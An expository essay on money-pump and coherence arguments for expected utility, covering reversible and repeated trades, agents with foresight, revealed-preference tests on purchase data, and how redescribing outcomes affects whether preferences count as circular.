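# Reversible trades, repeated trades and death in coherence arguments for expected utility

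## What do coherence arguments claim, and what trading do they assume?

A coherence argument is an argument that an agent with inconsistent preferences will, in some situation, lose something it values and get nothing for it. On the usual account, consistent preferences are those of an expected utility maximiser. Such an agent chooses as if it had assigned a number to every possible outcome, weighted each number by the outcome's probability, and taken the option with the highest total. Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts in 2021, reconstructed the claim as advice to put consistent numbers on whatever you care about and maximise their expected sum. Philosophers use such arguments to defend a standard of rational preference, but Grace was discussing their use to predict that advanced AI systems will consistently pursue goals.

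Most of these arguments describe an agent making a series of trades. The agent accepts each swap because it prefers what is offered to what it holds, yet after a few swaps it is worse off than if it had refused them all. How much such an argument proves depends on what it assumes about the trading. Some versions assume that the agent can get back what it gave up, some assume a long run of offers, and most assume that the agent survives to take the next offer.

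### The four axioms and the theorem

Write A ≻ B when the agent prefers A to B, A ~ B when it is indifferent, and A ≽ B when A is at least as good in its eyes. The things it compares are lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with its probability, and a sure thing is a lottery with one outcome. The expression pX + (1−p)Z stands for a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. Four axioms constrain preferences over lotteries:

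- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The agent can always compare, even if the comparison ends in a tie.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z for every Z and every p above 0 and up to 1. Mixing the same third thing into both sides leaves the preference as it was.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some p and q strictly between 0 and 1 give pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z. Nothing is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it cannot be outweighed.

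Independence is the least obvious of these, and the essay *Why you must maximize expected utility* illustrates it with a bet on a fair coin. A correct call of heads pays $10,000, a correct call of tails pays $100, and a wrong call pays $1 either way. You would bet heads. Now add a 3% chance that the organiser cancels the game and sends you a book instead. Your bet doesn't affect the chance of cancellation, so you should still bet heads.

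John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u assigns each outcome a number such that X ≽ Y exactly when the probability-weighted average of u is at least as high under X as under Y. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, so au + b works equally well for any positive a and any b.

An example with three outcomes, 0, 40 and 100 units of money, shows how preferences determine utilities. Let u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1. The axioms imply that the agent finds a sure 40 exactly as good as some chance of 100 (and otherwise 0). If that chance is 60%, then u(40) = 0.6. A fair coin toss between 40 and 0 is then as good to the agent as a 30% chance of 100 (half of 60%), so its utility is 0.3. Every lottery over the three amounts can be reduced in this way to a chance of 100, and the agent prefers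 the lottery with the larger chance.

A 60% chance of 100 units is worth 60 on average, but this agent would trade it for 40. It maximises expected utility but not expected value, which is the average amount of money. The axioms do not determine the shape of u, so a defence of all four does not show that an agent should choose by average money or average lives saved.

### What the theorem leaves out

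The theorem shows only that if an agent's preferences obey the axioms, a utility function exists. It involves neither loss nor trade. To conclude that an agent ought to have a utility function, or will have one, we still need a reason to expect the axioms to hold. The coherence argument is supposed to provide that reason by showing that an agent loses something if it violates them.

The popular statement of the argument does not separate the two. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argued that a large family of "coherence theorems" all point to expected utility. He tests whether an agent follows a dominated strategy, a course of action that does strictly worse than another the agent could have followed. In his example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for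 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples for nothing, however much she values oranges.

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that there are no coherence theorems, by which he meant proofs that any agent whose choices do not maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not prove this, because it assumes the axioms of expected utility from the start. Dutch book theorems show that an agent with inconsistent probabilities will accept sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem, a result from statistics about which decision rules avoid domination, comes closest, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

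Commenters replied that the definition was too narrow. They argued that the theorems are real and bear on whether an agent is coherent, and that any statement of a theorem in ordinary English drops some of its assumptions. One commenter proved a small theorem of the missing sort: if an agent puts a price on every swap, and nobody can profit by leading it through a cycle of trades, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than having a utility function. The remaining disagreement was mostly about words, except for the question of whether any threat of loss can force an agent to have complete preferences. Thornley seems right that an argument about loss needs premises about which trades the agent will face and how it will respond to them, and that the axioms contain no such premises.

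*Let's look for coherence theorems*, a later post, tried to state the missing theorem precisely and found a counterexample. A player may pass, or may play and name a whole number. If the number matches a hidden one, the player loses; otherwise the player wins. Passing is not dominated, because every number loses in some state of the world. Yet no expected utility maximiser would pass, whatever their probabilities and utilities. Suppose winning is better than passing by a, and losing is worse than passing by b. Because there are infinitely many numbers, some number n must have a probability P of being the hidden one that is smaller than a/(a+b). Naming n is then better than passing by a − P(a+b) in expected utility, which is above zero.

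A commenter answered that strict domination is too weak a test, since a player who turns down every bet that could conceivably lose would pass it. That is a fair objection, but the popular argument uses domination as its test. The post's author thought the conjecture holds for games settled by a single choice, by the complete class theorem. This presumably means a choice among finitely many options, since otherwise the player could name the number in one move and the counterexample would apply again. The author left open whether the conjecture holds for longer games with a fixed limit on their length.

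The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues more carefully in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He defends the axioms one at a time, as requirements of rationality, and says what else each defence assumes. He defines a money-pump argument as one showing that an otherwise rational agent who violates the requirement would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. He finds arguments he considers compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only "almost" a money-pump argument for continuity.

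### The basic pump

The most discussed money pump exploits preferences that run in a circle. In Gustafsson's example, set in 1955, a new professor holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers C, an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays a lot more. He prefers B, an associate professorship at $5,500, to C because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and he prefers A to B for the same reason. The dean lets him swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and takes a $20 bribe each time. The professor now has his original contract again but is $60 poorer, and the dean is again suggesting contract C.

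Suppose an agent holds A and 100 units of money. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay 1 unit for the swap. It swaps A for C, C for B, and B for A, which leaves it with A again and 97 units. After n loops it holds A and 100 − 3n units, so after 33 loops it has 1 unit left. It spends that unit on a swap to C, then stops because it has no money.

Any consistent ranking would have prevented this. The argument rules out only circular preferences. There are six ways to rank three things without ties, and Yudkowsky, who tells the story with pizza toppings and a penny, notes that the argument does not favour any of the six over the others.

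However, the agent loses the 99 units only if several conditions hold. First, it must be able to get A back. The swaps are reversible trades, meaning that a later trade can undo each of them and leave the agent holding what it held before. This is easy to arrange with contracts because the professor never works a day under any of the three. It would be harder if he had to spend a year in each post before the next swap.

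For the agent to be ruined, the offers must also keep coming. A single loop costs it 3 units, and by Gustafsson's definition it has then already made its mistake, because it has paid for an A it could have kept. Ruin takes thirty-two more loops. Gustafsson does not think it matters how likely such offers are, because whether an agent is rational should not depend on whether it happens to meet someone who would exploit it. He also says he is not trying to show that cyclic preferences tend to have bad effects. His argument therefore needs no evidence about how often such offers occur, but this makes it less useful for predicting that agents with circular preferences will go broke or learn to drop them, since that prediction requires showing that the offers actually arrive.

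The argument also assumes that the agent considers only the current swap. Suppose instead that it knows there will be 99 offers and that trading ends the first time it refuses. It can then work backwards. It would accept the 99th offer, to swap B for A. Accepting the 98th, C for B, would therefore leave it with A, and it prefers C to A, so it would refuse. It would then accept the 97th, A for C, because it could get C and keep it. The pattern continues back to the first offer, with the agent accepting odd-numbered offers and refusing even-numbered ones. It therefore buys C for 1 unit at the start, refuses the second offer, and never pays to return to A.

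Gustafsson makes the same point with three offers and concludes that the standard pump fails against an agent with foresight. But if the exploiter can repeat an offer that the agent has turned down, up to three offers in all, an agent that reasons backwards from the last offer will pay for A. That proof assumes that the agent trusts its own future rationality even after it has chosen irrationally, and he thinks this assumption is too strong. His preferred pump requires neither this assumption nor a loop.

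Preferences must also stay fixed. If the professor notices his mistake after one loop and decides that he prefers A to C, the dean makes only $60. Gustafsson assumes that preferences stay constant throughout the trading. Commenters under *Why you must maximize expected utility* doubted that people behave this way. They argued that a shop may profit once from somebody's circular preferences, but a person who notices the circle will leave with their remaining money. Another commenter pointed out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem needs a similar premise, that the choice between A and B depends only on what A and B are. People violate this premise when describing the same options as losses instead of gains changes their choice.

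Finally, the agent has to survive. Suppose B is an absorbing outcome, such as the agent's own death, after which it can make no further trades. The swap from C to B is then the last one. The agent still does badly by its own standards, since it ends with B when it could have kept A. But it has not bought back something it already had, and nobody can run the scheme on it again. Gustafsson allows for such cases. His argument assumes that the pump is possible, which he calls a substantial assumption that someone might reject if certain outcomes cannot occur in the order the pump requires.

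### Two things called repetition

The money pump repeats the same swaps, and the options being traded never pay out. The professor draws no salary, and no coin toss is resolved. Because chance plays no part, the loss after n loops is exactly 3n units.

An agent might instead accept a hundred tosses of a fair coin, gaining 3 units on each heads and losing 1 unit on each tails, with each toss settled before the next. Its total result is the sum of the hundred results. It gains 100 units on average, and it loses overall only if 24 or fewer tosses land heads. The probability of that is less than one in ten million. Long-run arguments, which recommend choosing by the average alone when there are many independent gambles, rely on this kind of repetition.

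The two cases differ when the agent has only one chance, though they are easy to confuse because both involve an agent that chooses repeatedly. In a single loop of the pump, the agent still loses money for the same reason as before, but it loses 3 units instead of 99. With one toss instead of a hundred, however, the agent has an even chance of losing money, and it cannot actually receive the average of 1 unit.

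*Why you must maximize expected utility* raises a similar worry. A laboratory can put a person through ten sessions with small prizes and reasonably expect consistent answers, but someone deciding how to save the world does not face a series of similar, independent choices. The essay answers that an ideal reasoner could write down in advance what it would do in every conceivable situation, and so would make a single choice between complete plans. This argument needs neither kind of repetition. The essay also drops the appeal to lost money, after raising the possibility that an agent might violate an axiom only where nobody could exploit the violation. It bases the case for the axioms instead on what it takes to steer the world in a consistent direction.

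In some pumps, the agent pays for one swap before a lottery is settled and for another afterwards, so the exploiter needs a new lottery to repeat the pump. The researcher Stuart Armstrong calls these pumps weak, and reserves "strong" for pumps like the dean's, which return the agent to exactly where it started, minus the fee, without a lottery being drawn.

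## Does a money pump need trades that can be undone?

The dean could keep collecting because the professor always got contract A back. In *Money pumping*, Armstrong (2009) defines a strong money pump as a series of trades that returns both parties to where they started, with the same assets and lotteries, and with no lottery drawn in the meantime. The agent must find every trade at least acceptable and strictly prefer at least one, because the exploiter charges the fee on that trade. A weak money pump returns the agent to the position it would have reached without trading, but a lottery may have been drawn along the way.

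The exploiter can repeat a strong pump immediately, but can repeat a weak pump only if another lottery becomes available. Armstrong used weak pumps to defend the independence axiom and strong pumps to defend transitivity.

### Strong pumps and transitivity

Armstrong claims that an agent with complete and consistent preferences is immune to strong pumps if and only if its preferences are transitive. "Consistent" here means only that the agent never reverses a preference unless its circumstances have really changed.

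A strong pump cannot exist if the agent's preferences are transitive. In such a pump, the exploiter would charge for a trade in which the agent gives up T for S because S ≻ T. The remaining trades would lead from S back to T, and the agent would accept each of them, so T ≽ … ≽ S. By transitivity, T ≽ S, which contradicts S ≻ T.

Now suppose that the preferences are not transitive. Then for some X, Y and Z, the agent has X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z but not X ≽ Z. Since the preferences are complete, Z ≻ X. If the agent holds X, an exploiter can sell it Z for X plus a small fee, then give it Y for Z, then X for Y. The agent wants the first trade and has no objection to the other two. It ends up with X again, minus the fee.

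The second half of the proof depends on completeness. Without it, X ≽ Z might fail only because the agent cannot compare the two, in which case it might not pay for Z. Armstrong also assumed continuity, but neither half of the proof uses it.

The proof also relies on the agent accepting swaps that it is indifferent about. Armstrong suggested adding a trinket to each of these swaps and recovering the trinkets later. He also defined a strict pump, in which the agent strictly prefers to make every trade, and claimed that immunity to strict strong pumps is equivalent to strict transitivity (if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C). This claim is slightly too strong, because an agent with A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ~ A violates strict transitivity but has no circle of strict preferences, so a strict pump cannot exploit it unless the exploiter can add a trinket to C. Without trinkets, immunity to strict strong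 pumps requires only acyclicity, meaning that strict preferences never form a circle.

### Taking away the way back

Suppose the earlier agent, with 100 units and the circular preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, can swap A for C and C for B at 1 unit each, but can never get A back. It makes both swaps and stops with B and 98 units, though it would rather have the A and 100 units it started with. Because no series of trades leads back to A, the exploiter can't charge it for the same swaps again and gains only 2 units.

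Ending up with B may not be the kind of loss the argument needs. An agent with circular preferences over three available things always ends up with one it likes less than another. If it had stayed with A, it would have passed up C, which it prefers to A. The agent also received something new for the 2 units it paid. By Gustafsson's definition, a pumped agent pays for something it could have kept for free, but this agent has not paid for A.

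The trades would not reveal the agent's incoherence either. We can draw each possible holding as a point, and each accepted trade as an arrow from what the agent gives up to what it gets. If there are finitely many points and the arrows never form a loop, some utility function fits every accepted trade. One such function assigns each point the number of arrows in the longest chain that ends there. This number is finite because, without loops, no chain can visit a point twice. If the agent trades X for Y, adding that arrow to the longest chain into X gives a chain into Y that is one arrow longer, so Y's utility is at least one higher than X's. In the example, A gets 0, C gets 1 and B gets 2. Somebody who saw only the two trades would conclude that the agent has an ordinary ranking with B at the top.

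A refused trade can also show that an agent's preferences are cyclic. Suppose the agent holds A and is offered B at no charge, knowing that no other offers will follow. It refuses because it prefers A. It loses no money and completes no loop of trades, but no utility function fits all of its behaviour. The two accepted trades require u(B) > u(C) > u(A), while the refusal requires u(A) ≥ u(B). The condition about later offers is needed because an agent that expects a chance to swap A for C might refuse B only to keep that chance.

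Contract A is permanently gone, because another candidate has signed it. But a second university now offers the professor, who holds B, the same post as A on the same terms except for a slightly lower salary (A−). He prefers A− to B, so he accepts. He ends up with a worse version of something he could have kept, which is the same loss as in the original pump, although nobody cancelled any of his earlier trades. The arrows run from A to C to B to A− and still contain no loop.

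The argument therefore requires that the agent can reach a worse version of its starting point, even if the original deal can't be undone. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) describe the standard pump this way in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. The agent pays only on the last trade, and they note that payments on the other trades are unnecessary.

Because there is still no loop, a utility function still fits the three accepted trades. The construction gives A− the number 3 and A the number 0. Any utility function that fits the trades has to rank A− above A, which means ranking the same job with less money above the same job with more. The charge of irrationality thus depends on the agent preferring more money when everything else is equal, and none of the trades has revealed that preference. Gustafsson accepts this in *Money-Pump Arguments*. He says that freely losing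 money is not irrational if you don't prefer to have more of it, and that the payment can be in anything the agent does care about.

Gustafsson also has to assume that a suitable A−, a slightly worse version of A, exists. His principle is that if you strictly prefer X to Y, you also prefer some slightly worse version of X to Y. This could fail for someone who cares only about things that come in indivisible steps, such as whole pennies. Gustafsson says the exploiter could then offer a lottery between X and the worse version of X. The agent would lose only with some probability, but the exploiter would still risk nothing.

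Money pumps are harder to set up with things that cannot be copied. Gustafsson discusses an example from population ethics. Population A contains many excellent lives. A+ adds a great many people whose lives are barely worth living. Z contains the same people as A+, all with lives barely worth living, but has more total well-being than A+. Many people seem to prefer A to Z, Z to A+, and A+ to A, which is a cycle. But if each person could only have come into existence through the exact chain of causes that produced them, different choices could not lead to the same additional people, and nobody could set up the pump. Gustafsson replies that this view of personal identity is dubious. He may be right, but it is awkward for an argument about preferences to depend on rejecting it.

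It also matters that the agent ends with a worse version of what it started with. John Cantwell proposed a pump in which the agent picks one of three pairs (A− and B, B− and C, or C− and A) and then one item from that pair. The agent prefers A− to B, B− to C, and C− to A, so it always ends with a worsened version of something it could have had intact from another pair. But an agent that starts with A and leaves with B− doesn't have a worse version of what it started with. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz point out that it may even be better off than before, possibly at the exploiter's expense. Gustafsson adds that if taking a worsened item when the intact one was available were enough to show irrationality, agents with clearly rational preferences would count as irrational in some infinite series of trades.

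### What one loss proves and what repetition adds

A pump that runs once may cost the agent only a penny, and some critics object that such losses are negligible. Gustafsson, following the philosopher Frederic Schick, replies that being exploited is the sign of irrationality, so any payment for something the agent could have kept for free is enough to show it. This reply relies on Gustafsson's view that an agent's rationality cannot depend on which offers it happens to receive. Someone who rejects that view can say that circular preferences are harmless as long as nobody exploits them.

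David Lewis made a similar point about Dutch books. For Lewis, the fault is that you hold two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, quotes him as saying that the danger of meeting a swindler is irrelevant, since swindlers are few and you can refuse to deal with them.

If the loss is only a symptom, the argument might not need trades at all. Gustafsson tried this in 2013 by imagining the professor making a single choice from all three contracts. Whichever one he picks, he prefers another. Levy objected that preferences between pairs do not settle what somebody prefers when all three are available. He uses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering and staying at home to visiting Rome, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would then seem cowardly.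 Offered all three, Maurice can happily go to Rome. Adrian Piper also rejected the single-choice version, arguing in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* that cyclical choice has to take place over time. Levy concludes that both versions of the argument fail. But a series of trades at least avoids this gap, because each offer is a choice between two things, which preferences between pairs are enough to settle.

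Repeating the trades increases the loss, and with it the pressure to change one's preferences. In Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), an ice-cream seller announces that he will trade a customer with circular preferences round the same three flavours again and again, and after enough rounds she has no money left. Someone about to lose everything has a very good reason to work out what is wrong with her preferences, while someone who loses a penny once has little.

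Reversible trades let the exploiter reuse the same items. The dean needs only three contracts, however many times he repeats the cycle. If nobody can undo a trade, every swap requires a new item, so the 33 loops in which the agent loses 99 units would require 99 items.

### An agent that sees the loop coming

Schick also objected that a person who knows what offers are coming can see where they lead and decline to trade. An agent that uses sophisticated choice does this systematically, by predicting its later choices and choosing now in light of them. Like the agent that knew it would get 99 offers, it buys C at the first of three offers, refuses the second, and never pays for A.

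Dougherty noticed that the objection assumes an agent can refuse an offer and keep what it has. *Money pump with foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) had removed this assumption by making the exploiter persistent. There are three rounds, and the exploiter repeats any refused offer in the next round.

Whatever the agent holds in the third round, it will accept the offer, since nothing comes afterwards. If it reaches the second round holding C, accepting B leads to A− and refusing leads to B. It prefers A− to B, so it accepts. If it reaches the second round still holding A, accepting C leads to B and refusing leads to C. It prefers B to C, so it also accepts. In the first round, accepting therefore leads to A− and refusing leads to B. The agent makes all three trades and pays to get A back, knowing in advance that this will happen.

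The argument's weak point is its assumption that the agent still trusts itself after a mistake, which Gustafsson found too strong. Rabinowicz argued that only the last round could follow a mistake, and that the rational choice there doesn't depend on what the agent expects to choose later. Dougherty pointed out that this is wrong, because an agent that refuses the first offer has already made a mistake when it reaches the second. If the agent expects one mistake to lead to others, the backward reasoning no longer works.

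Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed their "upfront" pump to avoid this problem. The agent starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the trading. The exploiter first offers A− for A, which amounts to asking for money in return for nothing. If the agent refuses, the exploiter offers B for A, and if it refuses again, C for A.

The agent would accept the last offer, because it prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore effectively a choice between B and C, and the agent would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A− and B, and the agent takes A−. The agent pays to keep A, which it already has, because it knows that it would otherwise trade A for B.

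This reasoning doesn't need the assumption that the agent remains rational after a mistake. Suppose that refusing the first offer is rational. Then at the second offer, the agent still trusts itself to choose rationally. If refusing that offer were rational too, the agent would expect to take C at the third. But it prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer is not rational, and it would take B. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to B, which the agent likes less than A−, so refusing is not rational, contradicting the supposition.

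| Pump | Offers announced | An agent that judges each offer alone | An agent that reasons backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: a refusal ends the trading | 3 | Accepts all three and ends with A− | Accepts the first and ends with C |
| Repeated: the exploiter repeats a refused offer | 3 | Accepts all three and ends with A− | Accepts all three and ends with A− |
| Upfront: an acceptance ends the trading | 3 | Refuses two and ends with C | Accepts the first and ends with A− |

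The upfront pump uses one trade, with no reversal or repetition, and needs n offers for a circle of n options. It works only on agents that look ahead. A short-sighted agent refuses to give money away, refuses B because it prefers A, and ends up with C. An exploiter choosing between the standard and the upfront pump must therefore know whether the agent looks ahead. This does not affect Gustafsson's argument, which needs only one possible situation in which each kind of agent can be exploited, but it would matter to anyone predicting how much money agents with circular preferences would lose in practice.

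A large loss does not require repeated trades either. Suppose the agent would pay one cent more for the better of any two neighbouring options in its circle, however much it was already paying. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz then extend the upfront pump into a list of 100,000,002 offers, each costing one cent less than the one before. The list starts with A at $1,000,000.02 and ends with A at three cents, B at two cents and C at one cent. The agent accepts the first offer and pays over a million dollars for something it already had. It makes a single trade, but it has to believe that the exploiter would really go through the rest of the list.

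Dougherty's own pump does not use backward reasoning. The customer starts with a pint of each of three flavours, and the seller offers her the three swaps in turn. She prefers to accept each swap whatever she does about the other two, so she accepts them all. She ends with one pint of each flavour and less money. None of the swaps has to undo another, because any pint of vanilla is as good as the one she gave up. The argument works only if her taste for one flavour over another does not depend on how many pints she already has. Dougherty admits that it does not apply to somebody whose preferences are circular for single pints but consistent once she holds two or more. He also has to assume that her decision about one swap does not affect her decisions about the others. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz doubt this, because a choice now might make her less rational later.

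The upfront pump answers the objection from foresight, but the agent could still escape by resolute choice, which means choosing the best whole plan at the start and carrying it out. With circular preferences no plan is best, because for every result there is another the agent prefers. But the agent can adopt a rule that excludes A−, because A beats both A− and everything that A− beats. It can then refuse all three upfront offers and keep A. Rabinowicz agreed that a resolute agent cannot be exploited, but argued that rationality applies to each action separately, not to the whole plan, and so doesn't require resoluteness. He also questioned whether being exploitable proves that an agent is irrational, and his later paper with Gustafsson leaves that question open. Gustafsson has since argued that it does prove this.

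### Money pumps in purchase data

A related theorem in economics starts from what people buy. Suppose a consumer buys the bundle of goods xᵗ at prices pᵗ on each of several dates. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, say that the data contain a money pump if the consumer could have spent less in total by rearranging which bundle was bought on which date. Data with no such pump are called cyclically monotone. This condition holds exactly when there is a utility function U such that the bundle bought on each date maximises U(x) − pᵗ·x, where pᵗ·x is the cost of bundle x at that date's prices. Utility of this kind is linear in money, because each unit spent lowers it by the same amount however much the consumer has already spent. Lanier and colleagues credit this equivalence to Brown and Calsamiglia, in *The Nonparametric Approach to Applied Welfare Analysis*.

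For example, a consumer buys one unit of the first good and two of the second when their prices are 1 and 2. Later she buys two of the first and one of the second when the prices are 2 and 1. She spends 5 each time. If she had bought the two bundles in the opposite order, she would have spent 4 each time, so the pump is worth 2.

One direction of the theorem, that no rearrangement saves money if U exists, has a short proof. Let y be the bundle that some rearrangement assigns to date t. Since xᵗ was the best choice on that date, U(xᵗ) − pᵗ·xᵗ ≥ U(y) − pᵗ·y. When we add these inequalities over all the dates, the utilities cancel because every bundle appears once on each side. The actual purchases therefore cost no more than the rearranged ones.

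The other direction resembles the earlier construction with arrows. The length of the step from date t to date s is the extra cost, at date t's prices, of buying date s's bundle instead of date t's. If the data contain no pump, no loop of steps has a negative total length. Each date therefore has a shortest route from a fixed starting date, and the length of that route can serve as the utility of the bundle bought on that date.

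This condition is stricter than having a utility function. Suppose someone buys one unit of each of two goods when both cost 1, and two of each when both cost 2. She spent 10 in total but could have bought the same goods for 8, so the data contain a pump worth 2. But Lanier and colleagues point out that these might be festive goods, which people sensibly buy in larger amounts in season even at higher prices. An ordinary utility function fits both purchases. To test whether such a function fits the data, economists use a weaker condition, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which rules out only pumps that make money for the exploiter on every date. Purchase data can reveal circles of this kind because whenever the consumer buys one bundle, she turns down every other bundle she could have afforded.

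The resale behind this theorem is different from the dean's. An arbitrageur buys each bundle on a date when it is cheap and sells it to the consumer on the date when she would have bought it anyway. In the first example he sells her a bundle on the first date and doesn't buy it until the second, so he needs some stock to begin with. He also needs goods that can be stored and the ability to buy and sell at shop prices. He ends with the same stock he started with, but the consumer never trades anything back. She gets the same goods at the same prices as she would have without him, and his profit is the money she could have saved by timing her purchases better.

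Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, call the arbitrageur a fictional character and use his profit only to measure how severe a violation is. In two years of supermarket records from 494 households, they found that 396 violated the generalised axiom of revealed preference at some point. The typical pump was worth about 6% of a household's food spending, or $12.80 a month, and they could not rule out that errors in the recorded prices explained it.

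## When is an agent back where it started?

After one cycle of trades, the professor holds contract A again and is $60 poorer. He has also signed three contracts, and a morning has passed. If we describe his position only by his contract and his money, he has paid $60 for a contract he could have kept. If we also include the swaps, he now holds something new, "A after three swaps", and nobody has shown that he likes it less than what he had.

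Strictly speaking, no agent ever returns to exactly where it started. For example, a note in Arbital's *Coherence theorems* mentions that a person who keeps switching pizza slices also uses up time. A trade is reversible only if we ignore some differences between the situations before and after, and anyone who builds a money pump has to choose which differences to ignore.

### The chocolate bar

Two commenters on Armstrong's *Expected utility without the independence axiom* (2009), tommccabe and SilasBarta, argued about the Allais choices, a common pattern of choices that violates independence. Tommccabe claimed that an exploiter could money-pump people who choose this way by selling them gamble A for $5, swapping it for gamble B, buying B back for $4, and starting again, without either gamble ever paying out. SilasBarta objected that preferring one thing to another doesn't commit you to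 repeating the trade. Buying a chocolate bar for a dollar doesn't mean you would spend every dollar you have on chocolate.

Tommccabe agreed about the chocolate, because buying it changes your situation by leaving you with an extra bar or, more likely, a fuller stomach. But if the bar falls down a well and your chocolate insurance pays you a dollar, he said, you should buy another, and keep doing so forever if you place no value on your time. He argued that after the swaps you are likewise "in precisely the same position", so you should choose as you did before. SilasBarta answered that something about your state had changed after the swaps too. Someone replied that having made the swaps was a very questionable thing for preferences to depend on. SilasBarta asked whether it was questionable only because the argument would otherwise fail.

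In tommccabe's money pump, the agent loses a dollar every round, so "precisely the same position" is an overstatement. He has to assume that neither the missing dollar nor the swaps affect how the agent compares A and B. For the dollar, this is plausible at first but less so when the agent has only a few dollars left.

Another commenter said that if he gave up a certain $4 million for a 5% chance of $100 million and lost, he would regret it every time he opened his wallet. For him, getting nothing after turning down a sure fortune is worse than just getting nothing. *On The Independence Axiom* defends the Allais choices partly on these grounds and treats them as a reason to give up independence. But a reply to the commenter pointed out that if the regret is part of the outcome, these choices need not violate independence. They violate it only if we describe both outcomes as "nothing".

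### Any behaviour fits some utility function

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. *Why you must maximize expected utility* adds that an outcome should contain nothing else. By either of these usual definitions, whether the professor has returned to the same outcome depends on whether he cares about having swapped.

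Suppose an agent starts with A and 100 units of money and pays 1 unit for each swap. Its utility is the money it has left plus twice the number of swaps it has made. Each swap costs 1 unit and adds 2 to its utility, so the agent is right to accept every offer. After 33 loops it has made 99 swaps and has 1 unit left. Its utility has risen from 100 to 199, so by this measure the exploiter has left it better off.

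The trick works for any behaviour. A utility function can assign 1 to every history in which the agent acts throughout as it in fact would, and 0 to every other history. The agent's actual behaviour is then certain to get 1, the maximum. Even a robot that only twitches maximises expected utility in this sense.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this point against Yudkowsky's claim that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent. If every possible machine fits some utility function, knowing that an advanced AI system will fit one doesn't help us predict what it will do. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Richard Ngo (2019) concluded that Shah was broadly right, but that the issue was more complex than Shah had suggested. Ngo later added that he was no longer confident in the definitions he had used, but he stood by the overall argument.

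Philosophers call splitting one outcome into several "reindividuation". For Broome's Maurice, whose holiday preferences ran in a circle, we can split "staying at home" into staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down the mountains. He likes the first best and the second least, with Rome and mountaineering in between, so his preferences no longer form a circle. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović examines this use of reindividuation and discusses Broome's warning that it can make the requirements of rationality vacuous.

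Three options make three pairs. If we describe each option together with the one the agent turned down for it, we get six outcomes. Each outcome appears in only one pair, so the agent's choices can't form a cycle, whatever they are. We also can't learn from Maurice's choices how he ranks his two ways of staying at home, because nobody can offer him a choice between them.

### Which differences may count?

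Defenders of money pumps therefore face a dilemma. If outcomes include enough history, everyone's preferences are transitive and no pump exploits anyone. If outcomes leave history out, preferences can be intransitive, but defenders must then explain why a past swap or a missed million shouldn't matter.

Gustafsson does assume that the past is irrelevant in one sense. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* points out that all his agents, including those with foresight, obey Decision-Tree Separability, a principle on which the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. An agent that obeys it can't refuse a trade merely because of something that happened earlier. But the principle doesn't specify what the outcomes are, so an agent that likes having swapped can obey it and still count "A after four swaps" among the outcomes it can reach.

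*Why you must maximize expected utility* proposes a limit on what outcomes may include. In its example, Alice plans to give her employee Bob the same bonus as last year. Another manager then asks her to recommend somebody for a project that Bob would love. She needs Bob on her own team, so she doesn't mention him, and then feels she should give him a larger bonus to compensate. The option she rejected has changed her view of the remaining options. The author allows this if Alice can state her wish as a fact about the world, such as "Bob gets more if the company could have moved him and decided not to". Her wish may not depend merely on her being the one who decided. Otherwise, two AI systems with identical preferences could come into conflict merely because one could blow up the Earth and the other couldn't.

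A money pump needs a stronger limit than this one. The author builds outcomes from complete descriptions of the world, "past, present and future", so the professor may still care about his three swaps. The author also says that people don't in fact care about most things, such as how the atoms in the sun are arranged. That is true, and the professor probably doesn't care about his signatures either. But then the pump works against him because of a fact about his tastes that the axioms don't imply.

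Broome's own limit is stricter, since he counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A reasonable dislike of cowardice might pass this test, but a taste for having signed three contracts probably wouldn't. This limit restores content to the axioms, but someone now has to judge which preferences are reasonable, and consistency can't settle that. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) argues that standard decision theory assumes the description of a problem captures what is relevant to the agent, and so doesn't address whether the description is legitimate. If that is right, a money pump can't show that an agent is irrational on grounds of consistency alone.

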